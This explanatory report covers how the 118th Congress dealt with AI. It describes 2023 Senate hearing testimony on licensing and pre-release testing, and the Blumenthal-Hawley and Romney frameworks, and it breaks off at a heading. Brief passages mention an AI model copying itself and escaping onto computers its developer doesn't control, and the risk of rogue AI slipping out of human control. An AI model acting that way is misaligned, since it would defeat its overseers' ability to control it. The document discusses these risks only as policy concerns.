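# The US Congress and AI from the 2023 Senate hearings to the innovation-first agenda of 2024

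## How Congress makes law and what it faced in early 2023

The 118th United States Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, was the first to deal with AI as a matter of wide public concern. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee and suggested that the government might license the most capable AI models. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) is the official record of his testimony. Senators of both parties agreed that the danger was serious. Congress ended its term nineteen months later without passing a law on the risk that AI might cause mass death or slip irreversibly out of human control. Its main products on AI were two long reports that put innovation first.

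Part of the explanation predates AI. A bill has to clear many hurdles to become law, and at most of them a few people, sometimes one, can stop it by doing nothing. Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who then chaired the Judiciary Committee, said at the hearing that Congress was not designed for rapid change and that the Senate's purpose was to "slow things down."

### From bill to law

Suppose a senator introduces a bill that would require companies to obtain a license before they release a powerful AI model. The bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which the senator introduced it, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. If the bill hasn't become law when that Congress ends, it dies, and its sponsor has to start again.

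The bill goes first to the committee of jurisdiction, which normally handles its subject. In the Senate, it almost always goes to just one committee. In the House, a bill that touches several subjects, as one on AI can, may go to several committees, each of which works on its own part. Every committee receives far more bills than it can handle. Its chair, always a member of the majority party, picks which ones get attention and can stop a bill by not taking it up.

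A committee may hold a hearing, where witnesses give their views and answer questions. Hearings attract press coverage but have no formal effect. A bill can advance without one, and a long series of hearings can end without producing a bill. The committee acts on a bill at a markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments and then on whether to "report" the bill, meaning send it to the full chamber. Only a full committee can report a bill, so the subcommittee that heard Altman could not have sent one to the Senate floor.

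A bill reported by a committee is not guaranteed a vote either. It joins a calendar of eligible bills, many of which never come up. This still often happens to AI bills. Eleven cleared committee in the summer of 2026, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The two chambers differ most at this stage. In the House, the leaders of the majority party largely decide what comes to the floor. They can use a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments, but the bill then needs two-thirds of those voting to pass. They can also have the Rules Committee, which they effectively control, set special terms for considering the bill, which can then pass with a simple majority. A united House majority can therefore move quickly if its leaders want to.

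The Senate has no rule that lets a simple majority end debate on a bill. Opponents can filibuster, which means blocking the final vote by prolonging debate or threatening to. To end a filibuster, at least 16 senators must sign a motion for "cloture," which the Senate votes on two session days later. The motion needs the support of three-fifths of the chamber, usually 60 senators. The Senate can then consider the bill for up to 30 more hours before the final vote, which needs only a simple majority. Opponents can also filibuster the motion to take up the bill, so supporters may have to find 60 votes twice and use days of floor time.

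Majority leaders will spend that much time on only a few bills, so the Senate gets through much of its business by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to take up or pass a measure, and the request succeeds unless a senator objects. A senator who warns the leader of an objection in advance has placed a "hold," and the leader often won't make the request. For a modest bill on AI standards or research, unanimous consent may be the only realistic way through, so one senator's objection could be enough to stop it.

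If our licensing bill survives all this, the other chamber must pass identical text. The House and Senate can trade amended versions until one accepts the other's, or appoint a conference committee of members from both to write a compromise, which each chamber must then approve. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto, but this rarely happens.

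Congress funds programs through a separate process. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) distinguishes an authorization, which creates or continues a program and sets its powers, from an appropriation, which lets an agency spend money. A law might set up an office to test AI models and authorize $50 million a year for it, but the office would have no money until Congress passed an appropriation. Congress can also fund an activity that no earlier law authorized, and the appropriation itself then provides the authority. A program that relies on such funding alone is less secure, because Congress normally decides appropriations every year.

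Members of Congress often get around these obstacles by attaching a proposal to a bill that Congress will pass anyway. The usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly bill that sets defense policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), Congress had enacted one for 64 fiscal years in a row, and the latest ran to 794 pages. The *FY2024 NDAA Emerging Technology Provisions Tracker*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists it among the few "must-pass" bills of any year. Members of other committees regularly add their own provisions, but members of the two Armed Services Committees mostly run the negotiations over the final text, and they can drop a provision even after one chamber has approved it.

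AI laws had mostly passed this way. Members had introduced hundreds of bills that mentioned artificial intelligence since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nearly half of those were provisions inside defense or spending bills. The broadest, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which organized federal AI research, was one division of that year's defense act. None of these laws gave any agency broad power to regulate AI. A licensing law would therefore have been a new kind of AI law, and it would have needed far more agreement than a research program does.

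### Who controlled the 118th Congress

Republicans held the House and Democrats held the Senate, both narrowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 118th Congress* (2024) lists 222 Republicans and 212 Democrats in the House at the start, with one seat vacant. The Senate had 49 Republicans, 48 Democrats and three independents who sided with the Democrats, giving them a working majority of 51 to 49. By December 12, 2024, resignations, deaths and special elections had left the House at 220 to 211 with four vacancies. One Democratic senator had become an independent, but the Senate balance was unchanged. Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president throughout.

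With every member present and all Democrats opposed, House Republicans could lose four of their own votes and still pass a bill. Senate Democrats needed nine Republicans to reach 60 votes, even if they all voted together. Neither party could pass an AI law alone. The cooperation between the parties in May 2023 was therefore necessary to pass a law but not sufficient, because the senators who cooperated had no say over what the House leadership would schedule.

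### The terms of the debate

Congress passed no law on what is usually called catastrophic risk, which covers deliberate misuse of AI as well as harm from a system's own behavior. Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who led the Senate majority, opened a closed meeting on the subject with the example that someone might use AI to create a deadly new pathogen more easily (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement Eighth AI Insight Forum*). A faked recording of a candidate or a biased hiring program can do real damage, but it is not catastrophic in this sense. The distinction matters when counting results because Congress can pass several AI laws without addressing catastrophic risk.

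A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. In the spring of 2023 the obvious example was GPT-4, the OpenAI model that powered the paid version of ChatGPT. Because models keep improving, a law that defined frontier models by a fixed level of ability or computing power would soon cover models that were no longer at the frontier.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is harder to define. It commonly means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, so that the same system could do an accountant's work and a chemist's. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside Altman, used the term in roughly that sense and expected AGI to replace a large share of human jobs. Schumer conflated AGI with "super-intelligent AI" so powerful that people would see it as a "digital god." Those are very different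 things to legislate about, and a senator who says "AGI" could mean either.

Licensing means that a developer needs the government's permission, which the government can revoke, to build or release certain models. A recent example is the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared it with two other frontier AI bills in December 2026.

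Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous abilities before release. OpenAI did this with GPT-4, and Altman told the subcommittee that the company had spent more than six months on it, with outside experts trying to provoke harmful behavior. No law required this testing. A law could make it compulsory without requiring a license. The company would then have to run the tests and perhaps publish the results, but it could release the model even if the results were bad. The main difference is that under licensing, someone outside the company can block the release, and people who favor "testing" often disagree about whether anyone should have that power.

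Lawmakers also publish frameworks, which outline possible laws. A framework can be detailed and have well-known backers, but it has no legal force, and neither chamber can pass it until someone turns it into a bill.

### What had put AI on the agenda

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was clearly better, which suggested that progress would not slow soon. In May 2023, Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness."

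Some members of Congress had already heard about the severe risks. On March 8, 2023, Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, told a Senate committee in written testimony that AI posed grave security challenges for which the country was unprepared. His examples included novel cyber weapons and advanced biological weapons, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), a briefing for members of the new Congress.

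Two public appeals then drew attention to the subject well beyond congressional committees. The first, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was an open letter dated March 22 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. The signers called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not do so quickly. A week later Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The count eventually passed 31,000.

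The proposed pause got the headlines, but the letter also called on lawmakers to create new regulators dedicated to AI, track the most capable systems and large pools of computing power, require outside audits, and establish liability for harm. Its case for acting at once rested partly on a statement by OpenAI that independent review before training might become important "at some point." The signers replied that the point had come. The letter listed dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control of civilization, without making clear which of these a law should address first. No general pause followed, and Congress did not order one, but Schumer was still reminding colleagues of the letter that December.

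The second appeal, a single sentence, came on May 30, two weeks after Altman's testimony. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* reads that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The nonprofit's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three leading AI companies, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. Meta's leaders did not sign. The signatories also included Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California who would later help lead the House's task force on AI.

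Unlike the letter, which had demanded a halt, the statement proposed no measures. That surely helped it attract people who would have disagreed over any particular rule, and it made the fear of extinction very hard to dismiss as the worry of outsiders. But an executive could sign the statement and oppose every bill that followed without contradiction, and a member of Congress who was persuaded by it still had to work out what legislation to write.

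By late June 2023, Harris had counted at least 40 bills in the new Congress that focused on AI or had provisions about it. None had become law, but the Congress was only six months old. Of at least 75 such bills in the previous Congress, six became law. Harris lists subjects including disclosure of AI use, training for federal employees, export controls, and aid for uses such as weather modeling and wildfire detection. The listed proposal that comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk is a ban on letting AI make decisions about the use of nuclear weapons. The list does not include licenses for powerful models.

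## The 2023 Senate Judiciary hearings and the case for licensing

The idea of licensing AI models reached the Senate through the Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it and worked closely with Hawley. Both were former state attorneys general who thought Congress had been too lenient with the large technology companies. Between May and September 2023 they held three hearings on AI, with three witnesses at each. Five of the nine witnesses worked for companies and four were professors. Two of the five company witnesses clearly asked Congress to license AI companies, although the hearings are usually summarized as AI executives asking to be licensed.

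### May 16: Altman's proposals and their rivals

Blumenthal opened the first hearing by playing a recording of what sounded like his own voice warning about technology that outpaces regulation. Software had cloned the voice from his floor speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. Thirteen senators attended, more than the subcommittee has members, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

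The clearest account of what licensing would involve came in reply to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might do damage by rushing to regulate it, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it to kill everyone, on purpose or by accident. He then asked each witness to propose two or three rules in plain English.

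Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. He also wanted safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto computers its developer doesn't control. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, and experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit whether it met the standards. The agency would need agreed tests to justify refusing a license, and outside auditors to avoid relying on the company's word for the results. Altman did not say which scores a model would need, though he promised to send Kennedy more detail.

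Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked how the law would determine which models needed a license. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power used to train a model, although the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and when Ossoff pressed him he gave two examples: the ability to manipulate a person's behavior or beliefs, and the ability to help create new biological agents. Such a threshold would target dangerous abilities directly, while computing power is only a rough guide to them. But nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, whereas a company knows roughly how much computing power it will use before it starts training.

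Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, a conservative and the senior Republican on the full committee, made a different argument for licensing. He said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from a federal commission, and asked whether AI tools should need a license too. Altman said yes. Graham wanted an agency that could put a company out of business by withdrawing its license, which was about as strong a proposal as anyone made that day. Altman agreed that an agency should clearly have that power.

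Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, had trouble imagining a licensing scheme for something so vast. If the aim was to label fake images, she said, Congress didn't need one. Altman agreed. He told her licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today," but for the approach to artificial general intelligence, which might take a long time. There is a good argument for creating an agency before an emergency requires it. But by his own account, the rule Altman wanted did not need to cover anything OpenAI was then selling, which made the request easy for him to make and easy for Congress to postpone. It was also hard to reconcile with his answer to Ossoff, because GPT-4 could arguably already influence what people believed, and Altman had told Hawley that manipulation by such models was among his greatest concerns.

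Marcus based his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new medicines before companies can sell them. A developer would have to convince outside scientists that a model's benefits outweighed its harms before offering it to, say, 100 million people. A monitoring agency would then watch the product after release and could recall it. He thought the United States probably needed a cabinet-level organization for AI. Marcus's rule depended on the number of users, whereas Altman's depended on the power of the model, so Marcus's would have applied to products like ChatGPT straight away. Its weakness is that a model with few users could still cause a catastrophe, for example by helping one group design a pathogen.

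The third witness, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, an approach IBM called precision regulation. A program that screens job applicants would face strict rules whatever model it ran on, and companies would have to assess the effects of their higher-risk systems and test them for bias. When Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said, "I don't think so." Asked about licenses, she conceded that some tools might "potentially" need one. She worried that waiting for a new agency would delay action on existing harms, when regulators already had authority in their own fields. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. When Cory Booker of New Jersey later asked whether she could at least imagine needing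 a specialized agency, she answered "absolutely," but went on to recommend mainly more skills and resources.

Hirono saw that IBM's proposal to regulate AI by its use would be hard to apply to a model that can do almost anything, since the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud. The problem is worse with catastrophic misuse, because nobody planning a biological attack will declare that use. Rules on uses suit banks and hospitals, which regulators can find and inspect. Licensing the model is an attempt to deal with users whom regulators cannot find or inspect.

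At the hearing, Blumenthal quoted Altman as having once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," Blumenthal suggested, adding that this was his own biggest nightmare. Altman gave a long, mostly optimistic answer about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that jobs were not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman replied that he feared the industry would do "significant harm to the world." He did not mention extinction, although he signed a public statement about it two weeks later.

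Late in the hearing, Hawley listed the risks as lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of behavior and opinion, and damage to elections, then asked, "Did I miss anything?" His list left out long-term risk, though Marcus had remarked shortly before that they had hardly discussed it. Altman thought the focus on current risks was appropriate but asked the senators to make time for what more capable systems would bring.

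Hawley also raised the proposed six-month pause. Marcus had signed the open letter calling for it, but said he meant it as a call for attention and would rather hold back mass deployment than research. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he opposed a pause of fixed length. Blumenthal warned that the rest of the world would not wait, and Booker said nobody was going to pause. With a pause out of the question, licensing became the most demanding proposal with real support at the hearing.

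### July 25: the warning about biological weapons

The July hearing drew only five senators but dealt far more directly with catastrophe. *Partial Transcript of Recent Senate Hearing Discussing AI X-Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was compiled by someone who expected a handful of relevant quotations and was surprised by how many there were. *The Future is Here* (2023), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, counts the hearing as the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year and this subcommittee's second. Four days earlier, the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, which Blumenthal praised but called unenforceable. By then he had decided that the country needed a new regulatory body, and he listed licensing first among possible rules.

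Anthropic's Amodei gave the most specific warning of the series. He said that making a biological weapon involves steps a person can't learn from Google or textbooks, and that the need for rare expertise helps protect the public. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply that knowledge. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he told the senators that current models could fill in some of the steps, but incompletely and unreliably. He said that extending the trend by two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that models would fill in all the missing pieces, which would enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

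His forecast covered July 2025 to July 2026, and the developers' own safety reports began to change at about that time. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI classed its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. The companies had gone from seeing faint signs of danger to being unable to rule it out. The reports did not establish his stronger claim, that a model could supply every missing piece. An attacker also needs materials and practical laboratory skill, and safeguards can block answers that the underlying model is able to give. The forecast was still good, and it gave Congress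 about two years' notice.

Amodei asked Congress to secure the supply chain for AI chips and to make new models pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before any public release. Outside testers and government security experts would carry out some of the tests. He did not use the word "license" in his opening statement, but a company that can't release a model until it passes needs someone's permission. Although he wanted strict rules, he also raised a serious objection to any licensing law. The science of testing was in its infancy, he warned, and if nobody could measure the danger, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp." He asked for more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement standards.

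Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, called for licenses. License holders would have standard duties to evaluate and reduce harm, outsiders would audit them, and the government would restrict systems with unacceptable risks. He thought AI might reach human-level intelligence within a few years or a few decades. He estimated that good regulation could cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of perhaps 100. He didn't explain the figure at the hearing, so it is best read as a sign of how much he thought rules could do. Because some people would ignore any rules, he also wanted nonprofit laboratories in several allied countries to work on defenses.

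Bengio urged governments to stop companies from publishing more large AI models, a measure the other witnesses mostly did not address. Training such a model might cost a hundred million dollars, but once a company publishes it, anyone can cheaply adapt it to a new purpose, such as running fake political accounts. He told Blumenthal that governments could act immediately because very few companies were able to make these models.

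Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported everything the subcommittee had discussed: outside testing, licensing, a national agency and an international body. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, describes the central problem as how people can keep power forever over entities that will become more powerful than them. He compared the reaction to early warnings about this problem to humanity sending an out-of-office email to an alien civilization that had announced its arrival.

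Russell doubted that any regulator could keep up by spending money. By his figures, about $10 billion a month was going into companies trying to build AGI, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic research. He therefore wanted the companies to do the work. If a system broke a rule, such as by helping terrorists build a biological weapon, the company would have to withdraw it until it could show that this would never happen again. Companies that didn't understand their own systems would have to learn how they work or leave the market. This would be a powerful incentive, and it would require less work from the regulator than a full set of tests. But a recall comes after the violation, which may be too late to stop a pandemic, and a company can't recall a model that others have already downloaded. Recalls work best alongside approval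 before release, which Russell also supported.

Blumenthal took the testimony seriously, perhaps a little too literally. He told the witnesses that they all agreed superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away. Bengio answered that it might take a few years but could also take a couple of decades. Amodei's estimate of two to three years had referred to biological misuse. The senators also spent a good part of the afternoon on deepfakes, chip factories in Taiwan, the pay of data workers in Kenya and the shortage of women on country music playlists.

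### September 12: Microsoft and Nvidia

A few days before the third hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that included licensing, and they invited two companies to respond. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed it. He wanted licenses for the most advanced models and for high-risk uses, an independent agency to enforce them, and emergency brakes on AI that controlled infrastructure such as the electrical grid. He called licensing "indispensable" in some high-risk cases but not enough by itself, since agencies such as the FDA would still have to judge AI in their own fields.

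Ossoff asked whether a company would need the license to train a model, sell it or use it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Smith answered that it should mostly be a license to deploy. He compared the system to aviation, where Boeing can't deliver a new type of airliner to United until the government certifies that it is safe. A developer might also have to tell the authorities when it began and finished training a model, so that they could follow its progress.

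Smith then pointed out a weakness in the scheme himself. GPT-4 might do 10,000 things well, but it was expensive to build and only a few companies had anything like it, so regulating such models would be fairly easy. He contrasted this with a hypothetical small open model, built by an academic, that did four things well and that someone could use to create the next pandemic virus. A license required only for frontier models would not cover that model, while one required for everyone might be so burdensome that only big companies could get it. Smith said this was why the problem was hard, and he did not claim to have solved it.

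William Dally, chief scientist at Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train large AI models, saw much less to fear. He said uncontrollable artificial general intelligence was "science fiction, not reality." He described AI as a computer program that takes an input and produces an output, and argued that it can't do harm unless somebody connects the output to something harmful. He said people would always decide how much power to give AI, and should keep a human between the AI and critical decisions. Blumenthal replied that science fiction has a way of coming true.

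Dally's argument explains how a careful organization can stay in control of its AI, but it does not show that every organization will be careful. Marcus had told the same subcommittee in May about Auto-GPT, software that outsiders had built to let a language model use the internet and work with source code. People did decide how much power to give that system, and some chose to give it a lot. Keeping a human in the loop also does not help against misuse, because in that case the human is the would-be attacker.

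Dally's argument about enforcement was stronger. He said that even a very large model would fit on a USB drive and that developers could train one in a data center anywhere in the world. If the United States made it hard to build models, people would build them elsewhere. He concluded that the government could effectively regulate only how people used and deployed AI. Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in this view because it sold chips to AI developers, but the difficulty is real, and Smith agreed that licensing would need international coordination. Dally also accepted that high-risk services might need stricter licensing. He and Smith disagreed about whether the most powerful models needed a license regardless of their intended use.

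The third witness, Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought the safeguards both companies favored were too weak. He said transparency, efforts to reduce bias and ethical principles were useful, but called them "half measures" because they did not stop companies from profiting from harmful products. He wanted legal liability for dangerous designs and bans on some practices, such as face surveillance in public places. Hirono asked what a half measure meant for something as widespread as AI. Smith said the term needed a definition, but he bet everyone could agree that half measures were not enough.

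Kennedy said most senators had only a general impression that AI could make life much better if it didn't make it worse first. He did not think they could yet write an AI bill that looked as if somebody had "designed it on purpose," and he expected "baby steps."

### Who endorsed what

The table gives the positions that the nine witnesses took at the hearings. "Yes" means a clear endorsement.

| Witness | Hearing | License | New agency | Required testing |
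|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | May | Yes, above a capability threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Gary Marcus, New York University | May | Yes, on the model of drug approval | Yes | Yes |
| Christina Montgomery, IBM | May | "Potentially," for some tools | No, though she later softened | Impact assessments for higher-risk uses |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | July | Not in his opening statement | Not in his opening statement; more money for NIST | Yes, before any public release |
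| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | July | Yes | Called for national and international regulatory frameworks | Yes, with independent audits |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | July | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brad Smith, Microsoft | September | Yes, for advanced models and high-risk uses | Yes | Yes, as part of certification |
| William Dally, Nvidia | September | Possibly, for high-risk uses | Did not propose one | Possible certification for high-risk uses |
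| Woodrow Hartzog, Boston University | September | Took no position | Took no position | Called audits necessary but insufficient |

Among the company witnesses, only Altman and Smith plainly endorsed both a license for powerful models and an agency to issue it. Their companies, OpenAI and Microsoft, were close partners, and Hawley cited press reports that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI approached 49 percent. IBM and Nvidia were open to licenses for some risky applications, and Anthropic asked for compulsory tests. Google and Meta did not testify at any of the three hearings. The academics supported licensing more than the industry did, with three of the four in favor.

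Even the two clear endorsements may have been self-interested. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked the May witnesses what could go wrong with a new agency. Marcus warned of rules so burdensome that only big companies could meet them, which would keep out small competitors without making anyone safer. Altman raised the same danger and said the pressure should fall on companies like his own and Google. The proposal could still be right even if Altman's motives were suspect. Some of the companies later changed the positions they held in 2023.

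### Why senators kept talking about social media

Senators of both parties brought up social media at every hearing, usually to admit that Congress had handled it badly. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Durbin said the government had decided to give a new industry breathing space, and he was unhappy with the results, including child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales. Graham described a mother who complains three times to a company that its app is being used to bully her child, gets no reply, and can't sue after the child kills herself.

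The comparison was politically useful because both parties had failed, so neither had to defend its record against the other. Many of the companies were also the same. It also supported acting early, before AI firms grew too powerful to regulate. The senators knew the subject, and several had spent years on bills about children's safety or privacy online that stalled. Hawley said in July that he had heard a lot of talk about the big technology companies but seen "absolutely zero movement" toward a serious bill on the Senate floor.

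But the lesson of social media was mostly about lawsuits. Hawley argued in May that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and asked why Congress shouldn't simply let injured people sue AI companies. Marcus objected that a case could take a decade. Hawley answered that the threat of a huge judgment was still powerful. For a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, he may well have been right. Lawsuits are much less useful after a catastrophe, when the damage could exceed what a company can pay and many of the victims would be dead. The case for licensing rests on preventing the release of a system that could cause one, and Graham's comparison to nuclear plants and Smith's to airliners illustrated it better than the comparison to Facebook did.

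Altman told Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that comparing AI to social media was tempting but that "this is not social media." He had his own reasons for saying so, but the comparison did lead the discussion toward children, elections and privacy. It also encouraged senators to blame their failure to regulate social media on starting too late. Congress had known about the harms of social media for years and still passed very little, so starting earlier on AI would not by itself produce a different result.

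### What the hearings could produce

At a hearing, senators can put people under oath, get a company's position on record and learn things they didn't know. They can also send written questions afterwards, as several did after the May hearing. The printed record of that hearing runs to more than 1,480 pages, over 1,200 of which are a single report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group.

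Senators can't order a witness to change anything. In September, Hawley urged Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Hawley put at 13, and reminded Smith that he was the boss. Smith said his colleagues' one rule for him was not to make news without talking to them first. Hawley pressed him for several minutes but got no commitment, so Congress could raise the age only by passing a law.

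The hearings contributed to legislation. After the May testimony, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, which Hawley called the first bipartisan Senate bill to put safeguards around AI development. On the day of the September hearing, Klobuchar, Hawley, Coons and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, introduced a bill to ban deceptive AI content in elections. Kennedy and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had a bill to inform consumers when AI had generated what they were seeing and who owned the system. These bills addressed the problems senators understood best, and none would have required AI models to be licensed or tested for dangerous abilities.

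Licensing remained in the framework, and Blumenthal said he could trace its proposals to particular remarks by Altman and other witnesses. Persuading senators who had not attended the hearings was harder. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had noted in May that the Commerce Committee would have to help settle the rules on privacy and data, so even a united Judiciary subcommittee could not expect to write AI law alone. Klobuchar warned in July that without quick action the effort could "decay into not just partisanship but inaction."

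In September Blumenthal still hoped for legislation by the end of the year. Hawley thanked Smith for answering questions in public, because industry leaders were due to meet senators in private the next day.

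## Proposals to license or test the most powerful models

Two groups of senators worked on licensing in the 118th Congress. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted a single system to address most of the harms raised at their hearings. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and three colleagues wanted a narrower system only for AI that could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Both groups started with frameworks, but only Romney's group turned its framework into a bill, fifteen days before the Congress ended.

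### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In early September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework whose five parts CSET, the Georgetown research center, lists as licensing by an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection of consumers and children. According to the senators' statement, as quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023), companies would need a license for "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" or for models used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition.

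Under the framework, OpenAI would have needed a license because its model was powerful, whatever its customers did with it. A small firm selling face-matching software would also have needed one because of what the software was for, even if the model behind it could do nothing else. The senators had in effect combined Altman's threshold with IBM's rules on uses, which made the framework broad and gave many more companies a reason to oppose it.

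Companies would register with the oversight body, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). Applicants would have to test their models before deployment, as Infradapt's *Senators Call for Government Oversight and Licensing of ChatGPT-Level AI* (2023) reported. The body could audit applicants, and people could sue AI companies that violated their privacy or civil rights, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*. The senators also wanted export controls and sanctions to keep advanced AI away from hostile countries.

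The framework did not specify how to distinguish a sophisticated model from an ordinary one, or what test results a model needed. It set no deadline for decisions, gave no grounds for refusing a license and provided no way to appeal. It was also unclear whether a company needed a license to build a model or only to release it, which is why Ossoff asked Microsoft's Smith about this a few days later. An outline can leave these details open, but they make up most of a licensing law.

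Blumenthal called the framework "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for enforceable AI protections, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). He and Hawley did not introduce a licensing bill in that Congress.

### The Romney framework on extreme risks

On April 16, 2024, Romney, Rhode Island Democrat Jack Reed, Kansas Republican Jerry Moran and Maine independent Angus King sent a second framework to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. Reed's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, described it as the first in Congress to deal exclusively with extreme risks from advanced AI. It covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, but not deepfakes, jobs or children's safety.

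AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, describes the checks the senators proposed at three stages. First, companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing hardware for AI would report big purchases and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones. Second, a developer would notify the overseer before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four threats, and protect the model from theft. Third, the developer would need a license before releasing the model. The overseer could consider only whether the safeguards against the four threats were sufficient, so it could not refuse a license because a model was biased or might put people out of work.

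The overseer would issue licenses in tiers rather than simply approving or banning each model. It might let the developer of a low-risk model release it openly for anyone to download, but require the developer of a riskier one to sell only to customers it had vetted. This was probably the best idea in the framework, because much of the danger depends on who can use a model and whether the developer can still withdraw it.

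The four senators left Congress to choose the overseer, which could be the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a committee of existing agencies modeled on the one that reviews foreign investment in American companies. Commerce already contained NIST and the bureau that runs export controls. Energy had supercomputers, national laboratories and long experience with nuclear secrets. The senators invited comments until May 17.

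### Which models the threshold covered

The framework covered only models that were trained using more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers) and were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators took the 10²⁶ threshold from Executive Order 14110, which Biden had signed in October 2023.

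OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, estimates it at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Blumenthal and Hawley had named GPT-4 as their example, but it would not have needed a license under Romney's framework. The sponsors intended this, and their announcement said that the framework covered only models "still yet to be developed."

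The framework appears to have covered no model on the market in April 2024, but developers passed its threshold soon afterwards. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. That is five times the threshold, so the framework would have covered it. Companies rarely publish this figure for their newest models, so judging which models would need a license in 2026 is partly inference. But a general-purpose model that took as much computing as Grok 4 would clearly need one.

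### The first bill text

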